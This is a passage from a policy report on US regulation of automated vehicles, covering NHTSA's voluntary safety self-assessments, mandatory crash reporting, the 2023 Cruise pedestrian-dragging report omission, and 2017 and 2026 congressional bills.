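Pennsylvania was already doing such reviews. After the Tempe crash, its transportation department began asking developers for either their federal self-assessment or a state risk plan, plus confirmation that they met 12 safety criteria. For tests above 25 miles an hour, it asked for a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. Six companies applied, and the state asked all six for more documents or explanation before granting a permit. Applying was voluntary, but every developer testing in the state did so, partly because the permit signaled the state's approval.

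This is good evidence that officials can review test plans without an agreed measure of driving performance, and that their questions bring out information missing from a first submission. It doesn't show that the reviews prevent crashes, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules of this kind work.

The claim that voluntary disclosure was quickest is partly right, because NHTSA could invite reports immediately, while a binding rule would have taken much longer. But the agency could have kept inviting reports while it wrote the rule. Two and a half years into the scheme, most developers still had not filed, and Owens offered no evidence that they soon would. His promise to reconsider had no deadline and made action depend partly on agreement among the companies the rule would bind.

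### The status of the recommendations

The NTSB rejected NHTSA's request. By February 2021 the board had classified both recommendations as "Open—Unacceptable Response", meaning that they remained in force and that it considered the agency's answer inadequate. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, an NTSB page updated on April 21, 2026, lists them with the same status and describes the self-assessments as having "very limited benefit". NHTSA also still lists both as open.

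The other recommendations from the Tempe investigation have had mixed results. In December 2020 the board closed its recommendation that the association of state motor vehicle administrators urge states to review test applications, recording the association's action as acceptable. The board had also asked Uber to finish a formal safety management system. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving group, and the board closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The two recommendations to Arizona, to require a safety application and have experts review it, were still marked as awaiting a response in April 2026.

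In 2020 the NTSB also asked NHTSA to consider, when evaluating self-assessments, how well developers plan for school buses. The NTSB rates NHTSA's response to that request as unacceptable too.

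## Federal vehicle guidance under successive administrations, 2016 to 2026

Federal officials first asked developers for a safety assessment in 2016, and the request has remained in place through three changes of administration. Officials asked for less in 2017 and then left the request unchanged for nine years. They also stopped discussing major new government powers over automated vehicles in 2017, but returned to the subject in 2024 and 2026. Their focus moved from what companies should disclose to general principles, and later to removing regulatory barriers.

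### The 2016 assessment letter

The Obama administration made the first request in September 2016. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), NHTSA planned to ask each developer for a "Safety Assessment", a letter to the agency's chief counsel covering fifteen areas. A company would send one letter for each automated system. For each area, it would mark the guidance as met, not met or not applicable, and a named official would sign and date each answer.

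NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new automated feature on public roads. It also expected a new letter after any significant update, such as software that let the vehicle drive faster or in a different area. Sending the letter was voluntary, but NHTSA wrote that it might later make the process mandatory by rule.

Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx predicted "great compliance", according to Fortune's *Obama Administration Says Automakers Will Back Self-Driving Car Oversight* (2016). NHTSA's administrator, Mark Rosekind, said recent major safety rules had taken six to ten years, and a rule on self-driving cars would be out of date before the agency finished it. He expected the companies with the best approach to safety to eventually help NHTSA write binding rules.

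In the same policy, NHTSA described new powers it might seek. The most far-reaching was approval before sale, under which nobody could sell an automated vehicle until the agency had assessed and approved it. This could replace self-certification entirely or apply only to features that no federal standard covered. Either version would need a new statute, and full replacement would also need a large increase in the agency's resources. Because no agreed measures of automated driving existed, NHTSA's staff would at first have to rely on engineering judgment.

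The Federal Aviation Administration already approved complex software, such as airliner autopilots, in this way. But it told NHTSA that it dealt with only a few manufacturers, which rarely introduced an entirely new airliner, whereas carmakers bring out models every year. NHTSA also described a cease-and-desist power that would let it order immediate action against an imminent hazard. Congress would have to grant that power too. NHTSA neither endorsed nor opposed any of these ideas.

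NHTSA wrote that existing law let it require companies to report how they were following the guidance, to the extent that the reports would help it find safety defects. So when the NTSB asked for mandatory self-assessments in 2019, NHTSA had already said it could require them, at least in part.

### What the 2017 guidance removed

The Trump administration replaced the policy a year later, changing the number of safety elements in the request and much else.

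| Feature | 2016 letter | 2017 self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | NHTSA | The public |
| Safety elements | 15 | 12 |
| Possible answers | Meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable | Considered, or not applicable |
| Signature | A company official signs each answer | Not requested |
| Timing | Four months before road testing | Encouraged before testing, with no waiting period |
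| Updates | New letter after each significant change | Left to the company |
| Level 2 driver assistance | Covered by a similar assessment | Not covered |

NHTSA dropped three elements: privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. The Department of Transportation called the elements it revised "unnecessary", according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. Dept. of Transportation Issues New Autonomous-Vehicle Guidelines*. However, NHTSA wrote in a footnote to the guidance that privacy and ethics were also important for companies to consider.

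*NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defended each deletion. It argued that privacy is the Federal Trade Commission's responsibility, that registration and certification are the states' responsibility, and that there is no consensus on an ethical framework for automated driving.

The argument for dropping privacy is reasonable, since NHTSA is a vehicle safety agency. The argument for dropping registration is weaker, because in 2016 NHTSA had pointed companies to existing federal rules on identifying manufacturers and certifying vehicles. Those rules still applied after 2017, though, so dropping the element probably had little effect. The argument for dropping ethics is the weakest. NHTSA acknowledged that no single standard existed for judging a company's approach to any of the twelve elements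 it kept, and readers have more reason to want each company to explain its approach when there is no agreed one.

The loss of the "does not meet" option probably mattered more than the three deletions. A company using the 2016 form would have had to admit a shortfall or have an official sign a statement that there was none. "Meets" would still have been the company's own judgment of fairly loose guidance, but an investigator could later have checked it against the facts more easily than a claim to have "considered" something, which is very hard to disprove.

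If companies had followed the 2016 rule on updates, fewer outdated reports would also have accumulated on NHTSA's index. The rule might still not have covered Uber's switch from two operators to one before the Tempe crash, because it applied to changes in the vehicle and its automated system, not staffing.

NHTSA also dropped the discussion of new powers. Hagemann (2017), in *New Federal Guidelines Clear the Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicles*, welcomed this on behalf of the Niskanen Center, a think tank that had made its support for the 2016 policy conditional on such changes. He argued that companies should be free to operate by default while regulators watched and proposed rules only if a risk assessment justified them. This approach depends on regulators knowing what happens on the road, but until a federal reporting order in 2021, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly,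 from sources such as news reports.

The advice to states changed less. NHTSA had already said in 2016 that it did not intend states to turn the guidance into law. Within weeks, California proposed to require compliance with the guidance for testing in the state, Fortune reported.

### General principles, 2018 to 2021

In 2016, NHTSA planned to revise its policy about once a year. The Department of Transportation kept publishing documents, but they became increasingly general. *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, from 2018, built on the 2017 guidance without replacing it, according to *USDOT Releases New Guidance for Automated Vehicles*. Its successor, from January 2020, set out principles such as security, privacy and the protection of intellectual property for 38 federal departments and agencies. It also included a government promise to promote voluntary consensus standards but did not specify which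 ones, as Tom's Hardware (2020) pointed out. The last document, a 38-page "comprehensive plan", came out in January 2021 and was one of Secretary Elaine Chao's final announcements before she resigned, according to FreightWaves' *DOT plots path for automated trucking*. None of the three changed what a company should put in a self-assessment. In 2025, NHTSA still described the 2017 guidance as its most recent policy on self-assessments.

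### AV STEP

The Biden administration left the 2017 guidance in place. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the current U.S. Department of Transportation accused the Biden administration of "AV policy inaction". The charge is fair for technical guidance, but the Biden administration also introduced mandatory crash reporting in 2021 and proposed a more demanding voluntary scheme in December 2024.

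The proposal was the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program, or AV STEP. Participation would be voluntary, Claims Journal reported, but applicants would need an independent assessment of their safety processes. They would also give NHTSA information about the design, development and operation of their vehicles, and report crashes and other problems. NHTSA would decide whether to admit them.

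AV STEP would have added an outside reviewer and a regulator able to reject applications, both of which the self-assessment lacked. Participation would still have been voluntary, and the companies with the weakest safety processes would have had the most reason to stay out.

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, expected AV STEP to be "a completely useless paperwork drill" in which companies swore they were doing the right thing. Safety advocates objected that the proposal set no performance standards, such as whether a vehicle could see objects in poor visibility. NHTSA wrote in the proposal that it did not yet have the data or metrics for such standards, and that the program would help it gather them. Cummings was right that a company could have joined without its vehicles passing any federal test of their driving. But her description fits the existing self-assessment better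 than AV STEP, which would have required independent review and continuing reports. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, another critic, considered the data reporting one of the proposal's few good points.

Timing probably hurt AV STEP more than its design did. Unlike the 2017 guidance, it was a proposed rule, with about 60 days for comments and then months or years of further work, and the administration had only weeks left in office. NHTSA did not mention AV STEP when it summarized its work on automated vehicles in July 2026. The agency has probably shelved the program, though it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the proposal.

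### The 2025 framework

On April 24, 2025, the second Trump administration announced a framework whose principles were to prioritize safety on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented it as part of a race with China, according to The Washington Times (2025). The department simplified crash reporting but kept it mandatory, and it let vehicles built in the United States qualify for research exemptions that had been limited to imports.

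Two months earlier, the government had cut more than two dozen NHTSA employees, many of whom oversaw the safety of automated vehicles. Losing them would make it harder for the agency to evaluate self-assessments if it ever decided to. NHTSA's July 2026 account of the framework's first 15 months covered exemptions, crash reports, equipment standards and international work in detail, but not the self-assessments.

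### The 2026 docket and National Strategy

In summer 2026, NHTSA opened a docket for public comments on its first new technical guidance for automated vehicles in nine years. The topics include behavior after a crash and safety management systems, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

A safety management system is how a company organizes the work of finding and controlling risks, including who is responsible for it. The Tempe crash exposed a gap in the 2017 list that guidance on these systems could help fill.

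NHTSA plans to take comments on draft chapters for at least a year and then combine the chapters into a final document, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving*. On that schedule, the final version is unlikely before the second half of 2027. NHTSA was still preparing the guidance in September 2026, and it did not indicate when it announced the docket whether it would keep the self-assessment. The revision still gives critics of the scheme an opening, because it removes the procedural reason NHTSA gave for rejecting the IIHS proposal on data sharing.

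The U.S. Department of Transportation published its National Strategy on September 3, 2026. The department's *America Leads* (2026) describes it as a unified approach focused on fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The strategy's goals are safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation, and easier travel across state lines. According to Fischer, it creates no binding obligations and supersedes the department's policy statements going back to 2016. It is unclear whether these include the 2017 technical guidance, but NHTSA is still writing a successor to that guidance, so companies can probably treat it as current for now.

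### New powers in 2026

The administration has also revisited the question of federal powers. In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems, national data-sharing, a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws, and an end to "restrictive deployment caps". Together, these changes would give the federal government more information and internal safety controls to oversee, weaken the states' role, and allow more vehicles on the road.

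NHTSA has meanwhile strengthened its control over vehicles that need an exemption from equipment standards. It used to attach either one fixed set of conditions to an exemption or none. Under a process announced in June 2025, NHTSA can issue an "operational authorization" that limits how a company uses its exempted vehicles, and can change those limits as the technology develops or problems appear. In 2026 it approved an exemption with adaptable oversight for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

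This is the closest the agency has come to the pre-sale approval it discussed in 2016, because Zoox could not deploy these vehicles commercially without permission. But the agency has this control only while such vehicles need an exemption, and NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it updates the equipment standards. Unless a new driving standard or statute replaces this control, the agency could lose it just as vehicles without steering wheels become common.

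### Why the self-assessment survived

Formally, the self-assessment is a revision of the Obama administration's letter. The White House budget office opened the file in December 2016, and NHTSA filed revisions in January 2018, May 2021 and February 2025. It filed the latest on February 26, two days before the approval noted in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* was due to expire. Officials under both parties have thus continued the request, and the budget office has now cleared it until April 2028.

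The voluntary scheme's survival under successive administrations is weak evidence that officials found it useful, because keeping it required little of them. NHTSA maintains a page of links to the reports and renews the paperwork about every three years, but it doesn't have to read or judge the reports. When the NTSB repeated its recommendations during the latest renewal, NHTSA replied that the reports would stay voluntary because the 2017 guidance made them so. This does not answer the NTSB's objection, since NHTSA wrote the guidance and can revise it.

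### Whether guidance drifts more than rules

Binding rules change too, so a company that plans around a federal rule cannot assume that the next administration will keep it unchanged. NHTSA published 14 final rules on June 3, 2026, to remove obsolete text from its regulations, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The agency has also proposed changes to the standards for gear displays, windshield wipers, tire labels and brakes, and has amended the crash-reporting order.

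The guidance's twelve elements have not changed since 2017. In that respect it has been more stable than the rules, but mostly because NHTSA neglected it. The agency had promised regular updates, but no law required it to make them as driverless taxis went from tests to commercial service.

Guidance differs more clearly from a safety standard in how easily an agency can remove large parts of it at once. NHTSA took public comments on the 2016 policy, but it could then publish a new document that dropped the signed answers, the four months' notice and the option to admit a shortfall. To make comparable cuts to a safety standard, it would ordinarily have to go through the full rulemaking process.

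Rules also leave less doubt than guidance does about what is in force. When NHTSA amends a standard, it changes numbered text that companies can look up, and the rest of the standard still binds them. But a developer reading the National Strategy in September 2026 had to infer whether the 2017 guidance still applied.

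## Mandatory crash reporting since 2021

NHTSA ordered the same industry to report crashes in June 2021, about 16 months after it refused to make self-assessments mandatory. The Standing General Order covers individual collisions, which is much narrower than a company's whole approach to safety. But companies that ignore it face fines, so the order shows what the regulator could obtain once developers had a legal duty to report.

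### The legal power

NHTSA could require crash reports without a new statute or vehicle standard because the Vehicle Safety Act already let it "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) explains that an automated driving system counts as motor vehicle equipment under the Act, and that the agency needs timely information about crashes to find defects in these systems. A reporting order requires only facts about a crash, so NHTSA could issue one even though there was no agreed test of good driving.

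The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves, so the agency must keep adding new entrants. In May 2026 the service list had 106 companies, including carmakers, truck makers, shuttle operators and software firms. It included Honda and Hyundai, which are missing from NHTSA's index of self-assessments, and BMW and Bosch, whose self-assessments have disappeared from the index.

### Which crashes count

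The order's current terms took effect on June 16, 2025, and apply to crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. This includes crashes just after the system hands control to a person. The order also covers level 2 driver assistance, but less strictly.

| Result of the crash | Deadline for an ADS | Deadline for level 2 |
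|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage expected to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

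The deadlines run from when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. If it later learns something materially new about a crash it reported under the five-day rule, it must file an update.

The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue to compel a response. Companies can request confidentiality only for the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash.

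### The 2025 amendment

Earlier versions of the order set tighter deadlines. A company had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to file an update on the tenth day. In 2023, NHTSA added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023).

After the 2024 election, one of Donald Trump's transition teams recommended scrapping the order, according to a Reuters report cited by Consumer Reports (2025). NHTSA kept the order but eased it three months into the new administration. It dropped the one-day deadline, added the $1,000 threshold, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. It also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes to report. NHTSA estimates that the annual reporting burden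 fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

The agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Consumer Reports objected that the new version left out some crashes and did little about underreporting.

Most of the cuts are defensible, because NHTSA had read thousands of reports and found that minor collisions rarely gave it information it could act on. In many of these collisions, another driver had hit a stationary automated vehicle. But a drop in reported crashes after June 2025 could reflect the new reporting threshold rather than safer driving. Outsiders also can no longer tell whether a company that files nothing for a month had no crashes or failed to report them.

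The current reporting requirement lasts until April 2028. NHTSA plans to write the order into its regulations, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop.

### What the order produced

After seven years of requests, 27 of 59 developers had published a self-assessment by October 2024. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counted 3,773 filings about automated driving systems under the order from 2021 to August 2026. Removing repeat filings and crashes outside the study's scope left 2,668 distinct crashes on public roads.

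NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours to prepare and a self-assessment takes 600. At those rates, companies would have spent about 7,500 hours on the 3,773 crash report filings and 16,200 hours on the 27 self-assessments. The order therefore produced a large public dataset with less than half the work of the self-assessments.

NHTSA now expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year, which is probably an overestimate. Jang's final dataset, after further exclusions, contains 1,622 crashes over the 20 months from January 2025, or fewer than 1,000 a year.

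Researchers have used the crash data for analyses that the self-assessments could not support. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) searched for patterns in 2,703 records of crashes up to July 2024. Jang used a language model to sort the crash narratives into standard types, then compared driverless vehicles' crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were also relatively rare. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas the two were equally common for human drivers.

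These results describe the mix of crashes and don't measure how often crashes happen. The finding on turns also depends on how well the model classified the narratives, and Jang could not fully check those classifications. Even so, the study covers every company that reported and uses events the companies had to disclose, including events that made their vehicles look bad.

### Missing mileage and uneven reports

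The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so the crash counts cannot be used to rank companies. In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage. The agency declined, saying the order was an early-warning mechanism and was not meant for comparing technologies.

Only a few operators, including Waymo, publish their mileage, so calculating a company's crash rate still depends partly on voluntary disclosure. A team led by Eric Teoh of IIHS used Waymo's data in a July 2026 study, which Jang cites, and found that its driverless vehicles were involved in police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the operator often has both the best data for judging its system and a stake in the result.

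Companies also differ in how much they know about their crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose vehicles transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. The problem is worst for level 2 systems in privately owned cars. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later, and of the other when NTSB investigators called a month afterward. Because companies only have to report crashes they know about, a company that collects less crash data has less to report. Robotaxi operators can less easily claim not to know about a crash, since their vehicles record so much.

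The narratives are another weak point, because the companies write them and can ask to redact them. Jang found that the narrative failed to mention an airbag deployment in at least 20 of the 112 crashes where the company had recorded one elsewhere on the form. The omissions may be innocent, since the form already had a box for airbags. But readers often rely on the narrative to understand what the automated vehicle did.

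NHTSA compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and investigates some crashes further, but it does not independently verify each report. In 2026 it rejected calls for independent verification, partly because checking would delay the reports. Avoiding delay is a good reason not to verify a five-day alert before the company files it, but it does not rule out auditing a sample months later.

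### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its system did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees briefed NHTSA by video call the next morning but did not mention the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise gave the agency the full video that day. It also filed its one-day report, which had to describe events before, during and after the crash,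 but omitted the dragging from the narrative. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise omitted the dragging again from its ten-day report on October 11 and first included it in an update on November 3.

From October 3, NHTSA could therefore detect the omission, because it had both the video and a written account that did not match it. Other companies' omissions may be harder to find because the order does not require video.

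The report helped investigators even though it was incomplete. On October 16, NHTSA opened a defect investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians. It did so because of two crash reports filed under the order, including this one, and public reports of other incidents. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on November 7. It said the updated version would have kept the car stationary after the collision. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), investigators also analyzed 2,759 incident reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one.

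### Federal penalties

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. NHTSA did not explain the figure in the consent order, but it is roughly what Cruise would owe if fined the current daily maximum for each incomplete report until November 3. Cruise also reviewed its earlier filings and added details to four reports of low-speed crashes.

The consent order required more information from Cruise than either the general order or a self-assessment. Every 90 days, Cruise had to tell NHTSA how many miles its vehicles had driven in each zip code, which traffic violations it knew of, and what major software changes it had made. It also had to give the safety thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or cut back its service.

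Two months later, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that the company cooperate and set up a compliance program. By January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating, so NHTSA had little time to use the new reports.

### California's permits and reports

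California had already imposed a heavier sanction. The state requires companies to get separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles to test automated vehicles on public roads with a driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a robotaxi company may charge passengers. It had recently allowed Cruise to do so, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024).

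After the crash, the motor vehicle department withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless cars. Fortune (2024) called this a suspension, while Chapman (2024), in the AP story *NHTSA*, called it a revocation. State regulators said the cars were a danger to the public. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide, although California's authority applied only within the state. General Motors replaced much of Cruise's leadership and cut about a quarter of its workforce. These events cost the company far more than the $2 million in federal fines and happened much sooner.

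California's reports have some of the same limits as the federal data. The state's annual disengagement reports count how often a test vehicle's automation gave up control. Lin and colleagues point out that these reports were not designed to rank companies. Developers choose different routes and testing strategies, and the reports leave out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California has since adopted rules that expand its safety reporting beyond disengagements.

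### The same omission in a voluntary report

Cruise omitted facts about what happened after the impact, even though it had a binding duty to report them by a fixed date. That duty made the omission a violation that NHTSA could penalize.

If Cruise had left the dragging out of a self-assessment instead, it would not have violated a reporting order, and NHTSA would have had no basis for the $1.5 million penalty. The agency could still have investigated and sought a recall, and California could still have acted on the permit. A criminal charge would have been harder to bring, because prosecutors accused Cruise of trying to influence a federal investigation. A self-assessment is a general report to the public, usually published when no investigation is under way. Laws against deceiving consumers or investors might have applied, but someone would have had to show that the omission misled them.

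Cruise could have left the crash out of a voluntary self-assessment without hiding anything, because NHTSA's guidance does not call for accounts of individual crashes. It covers how a vehicle behaves after a crash and how it reaches a "minimal risk condition". Cruise could have truthfully written that its cars were designed to pull out of traffic after some collisions. The car dragged the pedestrian while performing this maneuver, but most readers would have taken the description for a safety feature.

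## Whether voluntary guidance delayed binding vehicle rules

Nine years after NHTSA first invited self-assessments, no federal rule covers how well an automated vehicle drives. One explanation is that NHTSA's voluntary guidance took the place of regulation, and that binding federal rules on ADS safety would have come sooner without it.

The voluntary guidance could have delayed a reporting rule without affecting a driving standard. A reporting rule would make every developer file a safety report, as the NTSB recommended in 2019, and NHTSA believed it already had the power to require at least some reports. A driving standard would set a level of performance that the software must reach, which required tests that nobody had developed.

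### The bills of 2017

Congress came closest to requiring safety reports in September 2017, the same month NHTSA issued its guidance. On September 6, the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388) by voice vote. The bill would have given NHTSA two years to write a rule requiring developers to submit "safety assessment certifications". Until then, developers would have had to send the assessment letters described in NHTSA's 2016 policy, so the voluntary request would have become mandatory almost immediately.

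A month later, a Senate committee approved a companion bill, AV START (S. 1885). It would have required a "safety evaluation report" on subjects that largely matched NHTSA's list, such as cybersecurity and crashworthiness. Neither bill would have let NHTSA delay testing or sales while it reviewed a report.

The Congressional Research Service records that neither bill became law. AV START never reached a full Senate vote. Several Democratic senators blocked quick passage because they thought the bill's safety protections were too weak. They also objected that it would override state safety rules before federal ones existed, and that companies could force injured people into private arbitration instead of court. The Tempe crash in March 2018 made the bill harder to pass, and a last attempt to attach it to year-end legislation failed that December.

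These senators wanted more regulation than the bill offered. They did not argue that NHTSA's guidance made a law unnecessary, so the failure of the 2017 bills is poor evidence that the guidance delayed binding rules. If anything, the guidance helped the House bill's sponsors by giving them a report they could require immediately.

### NHTSA's 2020 notice

NHTSA first asked formally about a standard for automated driving in late 2020, in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on a framework for ADS safety. Such a notice is an optional first step that lets an agency ask questions without proposing rule text. NHTSA suggested that a full safety standard might be premature and asked which mix of guidance, disclosure and regulation would work best. Carmakers and developers generally favored continued guidance while the technology matured.

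In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the notice's status as "analyzing comments". By the service's count, NHTSA had considered eleven rules on automated vehicles since 2018 and finished one, a 2022 rule that adapted crash-protection standards to vehicles without driver's controls. NHTSA planned to withdraw the oldest of the eleven, a 2018 proposal for a national pilot program in which it would have monitored tests of highly automated vehicles.

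Companies told NHTSA in their comments that they preferred guidance. This doesn't show that the agency would otherwise have proposed a standard, since it had already expressed its own doubts about doing so.

### The planned driving standard

NHTSA has returned to the question of safety standards for automated vehicles. In its September 2026 National Strategy, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency." According to the federal regulatory agenda, quoted in Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), NHTSA expects to identify driving skills that can be assessed with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. It also expects to choose metrics to predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each skill.

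NHTSA's rulemaking is at the pre-rule stage. Fischer reported in September that the agency is preparing another advance notice, which would return it to the step it took in 2020. It would still have to publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule.

NHTSA's administrator hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The law firm Sidley thinks it is "not at all clear" that he will. The research schedule supports that doubt. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. If the consortium takes the full three years, it will finish about six months after the term ends. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety warned that the consortium's work should not replace a binding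 federal rule.

### The 2026 SELF DRIVE bill

Congress tried again in 2026, when Representative Latta introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, on February 5. Five days later, a House subcommittee forwarded it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat on the panel opposed, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). The subcommittee advanced eleven other vehicle safety bills at the same session, all by voice vote.

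Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a manufacturer could not sell an automated driving system without first developing a safety case. The document would have to support the company's conclusion that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It would include:

- a description of the hardware and software, including sensors and backup systems
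- the full operational design domain, and how the system performs each part of the driving task within it
- the hazard analyses and other engineering methods the company used
- the results of its safety analysis, with the criteria it used to judge them acceptable
- an explanation of how the system meets a list of competencies, such as responding to pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles, obeying traffic law and reaching a safe stop
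- a cybersecurity plan

The bill would have NHTSA issue a safety standard by September 30, 2027, requiring a safety case for each version of the system, so a company could not rely indefinitely on a report about old software. The bill does not define how large a change creates a new version. A safety case would have to include much more than the brief summaries NHTSA requests in a self-assessment. A company that wrote "extensive testing" would also have to give the results and the threshold it used.

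The bill would not require anyone to review the safety case or require the company to publish it. The company would give it to NHTSA only if the agency asked, and could start selling without federal approval. The bill omits both the routine evaluation that the NTSB recommended in 2019 and the independent assessment in AV STEP, which NHTSA has since withdrawn, according to Sidley. The public might learn less than it does now, because a company with a confidential safety case would have less reason to publish a self-assessment.

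The requirement would still be enforceable. NHTSA could seek civil penalties from a company that sold vehicles without a safety case, and could demand the safety case after a crash. Investigators could then compare what the company had believed about its system with what happened. But the company would choose its own criteria for acceptable performance, and the bill sets no minimum score. If NHTSA missed the 2027 deadline for the standard, it would only have to send Congress an explanation. The agency would have four years to recommend any further standards.

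The bill would also improve the crash data by requiring manufacturers to report their automated mileage every quarter for five years, which would let researchers calculate crash rates. However, crash reports could arrive later than they do now. Companies would have until 30 days after a crash or 10 days after learning of it, whichever came later, while the current order requires them to report serious crashes within five days of notice.

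### Preemption

The subcommittee divided mainly over state law. Under the bill, states could not ban the sale of an automated vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, or require companies to report the crashes covered by the federal system. They would keep control of traffic law, registration and insurance, and injured people could still sue under common law.

The effect on permits is less clear. California could argue that a permit sets conditions on using a vehicle and doesn't prohibit its sale. A company refused a permit could answer that it cannot sell robotaxi service without one. If the company won, the state would lose the sanction that stopped Cruise's driverless cars in 2023. A document that officials might not have read would replace it.

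Supporters of the bill want one set of rules for the whole country. Legis1 reported that Honda, which does not appear on NHTSA's index of self-assessments, told Fox News it supports "a single national standard". The head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association praised the bill's "clear rules, strong safety standards". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the bill "deeply flawed", and the National Governors Association raised concerns about state authority.

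By 2026, companies that once preferred guidance were asking for a federal statute. The statute would restrict the states while leaving the companies to judge their own safety, so supporting it did not necessarily mean they had changed their minds about regulation. But their support makes it harder to argue that they used the voluntary scheme to keep Congress from acting.

### The truck provisions

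A second House committee approved rules for automated trucks and buses as part of the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the bill on May 22, 2026. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes this committee vote, although its title suggests that the full House passed the framework.

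The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a performance-based standard. Manufacturers would have to show, through a documented safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. That is a more definite target than the SELF DRIVE bill's "unreasonable risk", although someone would still have to decide which human drivers to compare against and how to measure safety. The Eno Center describes the safety case as led by manufacturers, in contrast to a federally driven standard. The summary by Peters and colleagues mentions neither an independent reviewer nor approval before sale.

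The truck provisions would also require a human operator aboard any automated vehicle carrying mainly children or placarded hazardous materials. Remote drivers would have to hold commercial qualifications and be in the United States. A committee including labor, industry, police and safety advocates would recommend further rules, such as a limit on how many trucks one remote worker may oversee.

The two votes suggest that Congress can agree on a safety case when other parts of the bill satisfy both parties. The truck bill extended existing federal preemption to automated trucks, gave labor a seat on the rulemaking committee and was part of a $580 billion spending package. The SELF DRIVE bill had none of these advantages. However, the committee vote on the whole package is weak evidence of how many members would have supported the truck provisions alone.

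### Where the bills stand in December 2026

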